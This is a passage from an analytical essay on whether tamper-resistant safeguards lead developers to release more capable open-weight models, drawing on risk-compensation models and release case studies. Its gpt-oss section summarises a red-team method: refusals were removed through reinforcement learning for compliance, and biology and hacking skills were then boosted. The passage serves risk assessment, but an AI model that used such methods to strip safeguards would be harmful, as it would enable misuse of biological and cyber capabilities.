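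Chen and colleagues' last experiment is closer to commercial work. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one, with around 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Alignment training is a normal stage of product development, so an agent that does it faster could help a company release its next model sooner. Removing virology knowledge is a much smaller part of that process, so automating it would save less time.

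The spillover could be much larger if a company trained its agents on unlearning tasks. Unlearning experiments are short and scored automatically, which makes them easy to automate and also convenient for reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for good unlearning results would also get practice in general research skills. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses unlearning as one measure of general research ability, alongside rainfall prediction and product recommendations. How far such skills carry over between tasks is unknown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were among the best on most of those tasks but by far the worst on unlearning, which suggests that the transfer was incomplete in early agents.

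A developer who wanted to limit this spillover could use existing agents without training them on the task, or use a narrow system like EvoMU, in which a small model only writes loss functions. But a narrow system can find only the methods its rules allow. EvoMU's rules kept it from finding RMU, and they would also keep it from finding a method that removed knowledge by changing how the model is trained from the start.

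## Do claims of tamper resistance lead to wider release of capable open models?

Agents that optimise safeguards against a fixed set of attacks will probably eventually produce a model that resists all of them. A developer that trusts such a safeguard may then publish weights it would otherwise have withheld, which also releases every ability the safeguard doesn't cover. This spillover depends on what developers and regulators believe about the safeguard, so it can happen even if the safeguard doesn't work.

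*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish the weights of an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. This would hold back models that companies now publish with little testing. But release would then depend on whether people believe a model is tamper-resistant, which would make a claim of tamper resistance very valuable to a company that wants to publish a strong model.

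### Safer technology, riskier choices

When a technology becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously, which is known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the idea to a single AI lab. Other people do an amount of safety work S, and the lab then chooses C, which is how capable to make its AI or how widely to deploy it. If there is no catastrophe, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is how much the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls with C and rises with S.

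One function that fits the post's description is e^(−C/S). The lab then maximises

(C + k) · e^(−C/S)

Differentiating shows that the best choice is C = S − k if S is greater than k, and C = 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work | C, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | C, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
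|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

*Illustrative values calculated from the formula.*

Without a limit, every increase in safety work above 1 makes a catastrophe more likely. By its own standards, the lab is right to accept the extra danger in return for a more valuable technology. With a limit, safety work first raises the danger and then lowers it. The post suggests that this second pattern will be typical, as it was for aeroplanes. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular, since nobody would fly regularly if planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. The post doesn't claim that the effect is large for AI.

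*Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, from the research group Modeling Cooperation, presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competing companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough that makes AI safer at each level of performance also lets companies choose riskier, more capable systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole gain in safety. Total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

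The exception is a company that already operates at its "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. It can't respond to a safety improvement by pushing performance further, so the improvement always reduces risk. For open models, this suggests that a safeguard does the most good at companies that already publish the strongest model they can build. Risk compensation is more likely at a cautious company that is holding back a stronger model.

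### Twice as many models, one-tenth of one hazard

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers would publish 10 strong open models a year, each causing 10 units of expected harm. A new safeguard reduces the harm from engineered pathogens by 90% but does nothing about other harms, such as cyberattacks. Because developers trust the safeguard, they publish 20 models instead of 10.

| Share of harm that comes from pathogens | Ten models, no safeguard | Twenty models, 90% cut | Twenty models, cut is really 30% |
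|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 56 | 152 |
| 50% | 100 | 110 | 170 |
| 20% | 100 | 164 | 188 |

If s is the share of harm from pathogens, c the reduction in that harm and m the factor by which the number of models grows, total harm falls when

m · (1 − c·s) < 1

With m = 2 and c = 0.9, the safeguard reduces total harm only if pathogens account for more than 56% of it. If the safeguard led to only one extra release, so that m = 1.1, a share of just over 10% would be enough. If it led to none, any reduction in harm from pathogens would lower the total. But if the safeguard cuts the harm from pathogens by less than half, doubling the number of models increases total harm even if pathogens are the only danger.

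The last column shows what happens when developers expect a 90% reduction but get 30%. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argues more generally that a project does net harm if people think it reduces risk by much more than it does. They compare this to greenwashing and suggest publicising the difference.

The example probably overstates the harm from doubling the number of releases. An attacker needs only one model, so the twentieth similar model adds much less harm than the first. For the same reason, the example overstates the benefit of a safeguard if an equally strong model without it is available. The harm depends mostly on whether the extra releases are stronger than anything attackers could already download.

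The reduction may also differ for a stronger model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a formal model in which a parameter, θ, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety a company gets for the same spending. Data filtering may not follow this pattern, because so far it has removed more capability from larger models.

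### What OpenAI relied on for gpt-oss

The best-documented release decision is OpenAI's for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers attacked the larger model before its release. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

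First, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's capabilities. To make it better at biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it biology questions and laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions.

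The attacked model did worse overall in both subjects than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the attacked model scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than the existing open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and say that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

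Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals and measured how dangerous it would be afterwards, so the release didn't depend on a claim of tamper resistance. Filtering doesn't seem to have made the release possible either. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that halving.

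OpenAI also had reasons to release the models that were unrelated to safeguards. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions customers who want to run models on their own equipment, smaller organisations that can't afford proprietary models, and the spread of "democratic AI rails" through models made in the United States. The tests were probably more a condition for release than a motive for it.

The condition that a model stay below the High threshold after an attack becomes harder to meet as models improve. When gpt-oss was released, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. A developer that wanted to publish an equally capable model couldn't argue that it met this condition. The developer could still argue that a safeguard would keep the dangerous knowledge out, but the release would then depend on tamper resistance, which the gpt-oss release did not.

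It could also argue that other open models are nearly as dangerous. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports that on most biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the attacked version of gpt-oss without undergoing such an attack itself. Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable, because a release adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers each publish a model three points more dangerous than the last, each adds little, but the total increase is 30 points.

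### Would other developers have published anyway?

In biology, developers have combined open release with data filtering. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. The developers may have been willing to release these models only because of the filtering. They may also have intended to release them anyway and used filtering to make the release safer. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because developers of specialised biology models typically publish their weights, but the filtering alone can't show which is right.

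Some companies have released strong open models for general chatbots with little evidence about safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral, a French developer known for open models, had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further capability testing. Neither company seems to have needed a claim of tamper resistance to justify its releases.

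There seems to be no documented case of a developer releasing a model because it believed a safeguard would survive fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence that the effect is small, because companies rarely explain what they would have done otherwise, and until recently hardly any safeguard lasted long enough for anyone to rely on it. Better safeguards could create an effect that past releases don't show.

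### What the rules reward

Regulators could create the same incentive, but the rules in force in mid-2025 mostly didn't. In a July 2025 review, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights.

- **European Union.** A voluntary code of practice advises developers of general-purpose models, open or closed, to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor open models afterwards, it emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.
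- **United States.** President Trump had withdrawn his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting for advanced AI. The remaining federal risk guidelines were voluntary, and no enforceable framework specifically covered open weights.
- **China.** The rules on generative AI covered open and closed models alike, but concentrated on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights.
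- **United Kingdom.** The government had an institute that tests advanced models but no framework aimed at open weights.

Openness itself can bring legal advantages. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements, unless the developer makes money from them. Under Singapore's framework, developers of an open-source model are expected to release all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it. These provisions reward developers for being more open or not charging, but not for making safeguards last longer.

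A government could instead make the people who fine-tune open models responsible for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a formal model of a general-purpose developer and specialists who adapt its technology. Weak rules for the specialists alone can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. The specialists in this analysis are businesses that follow the rules, but someone who fine-tunes a model to make a pathogen won't, which is another reason not to leave safety to downstream users.

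If a government adopted the policy that Özcan and colleagues propose, much would depend on who tests the safeguard. A company that wants to publish its model has an incentive to choose attacks that the safeguard can survive. Requiring outside teams to attack the safeguard would reduce this problem.

### If open models are coming anyway

The main reason to doubt that safeguards lead to more releases is that developers keep releasing strong open models without them. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged behind the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026, it put the lag at about four months. If a cautious company withholds a model, another developer may well publish a comparable one soon after. In the formula above, m would then be close to 1, and nearly any safeguard developers adopt would reduce total harm.

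This argument is strongest for models that are no better than competitors' models. A company that is four months ahead can give attackers an ability four months early by releasing its model openly. Whether that matters depends on how quickly defenders could prepare.

Wider access can also be good for safety. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which groups are delayed when a lab keeps a model closed. Well-funded attackers may steal the weights, copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs or use a foreign alternative, while people who maintain software with few resources may have to wait. With Commey's baseline values, attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. If λ is a group's rate of finding one per year, immediate release increases the probability that the group has the ability at time t by

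e^(−λ·t)

After one year, the increase is about 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) and 50 points for defenders (λ = 0.70), so release adds more to the defenders' chances. The increase is largest, at close to 100 points, for opportunists, who are casual attackers with almost no other way to get the model.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove a published model's safeguards but that the safeguards still deter some opportunists. If so, even a removable safeguard is useful, because opportunists gain the most from release. This benefit shrinks when people share copies without the safeguard, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models already exist.

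Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, is best for some values of his model's parameters, so his results don't show that release is the better policy. But they do show why it would be wrong to count every additional open release as a harm. Besides helping defenders, open models can give users more privacy and local control, and outsiders can audit them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adds that open weights give researchers direct access to models most of them could never afford to build, which helps them find and fix flaws as well as advance capabilities.

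### A claim that nobody can withdraw

If a safeguard on a closed model fails, the company can take the model offline, but a published model has "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. If a developer releases a model relying on an overstated claim of tamper resistance, correcting the claim can prevent later releases but can't reverse that one.

According to the review of defences that Hossain and colleagues cite, overstated claims have been common. If a company had published a strong model because of a defence's original test results, other teams' tests would have come too late to change that decision. A safeguard on an open model also has to withstand attacks that people invent years after its release.

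Even a careful review may leave little time to find problems. The research organisation METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for attacking gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI was already assuming that attackers could remove gpt-oss's refusals, so the time limit was less serious than it would be for a model whose release depended on a durable safeguard.

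Automation could make this problem worse. If agents develop dozens of safeguards that pass their developers' own tests, outside teams will have to check many more claims. Agents could help with the checking too, but a developer can claim tamper resistance after only one favourable set of tests, and that claim is true only if the safeguard survives every practical attack.

One way to gain time is to give the model to selected defenders and testers before publishing it. In Commey's model, this gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the private period lasts τ years, the probability is

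μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)·τ))

Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the private period also lasts six months. With Commey's λ of 0.95, the probability is about 52%. Outside testers could use the same six months to attack the safeguard while the developer can still cancel the release. But six months is longer than Epoch's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, so a competitor might publish a comparable model before the tests finish.
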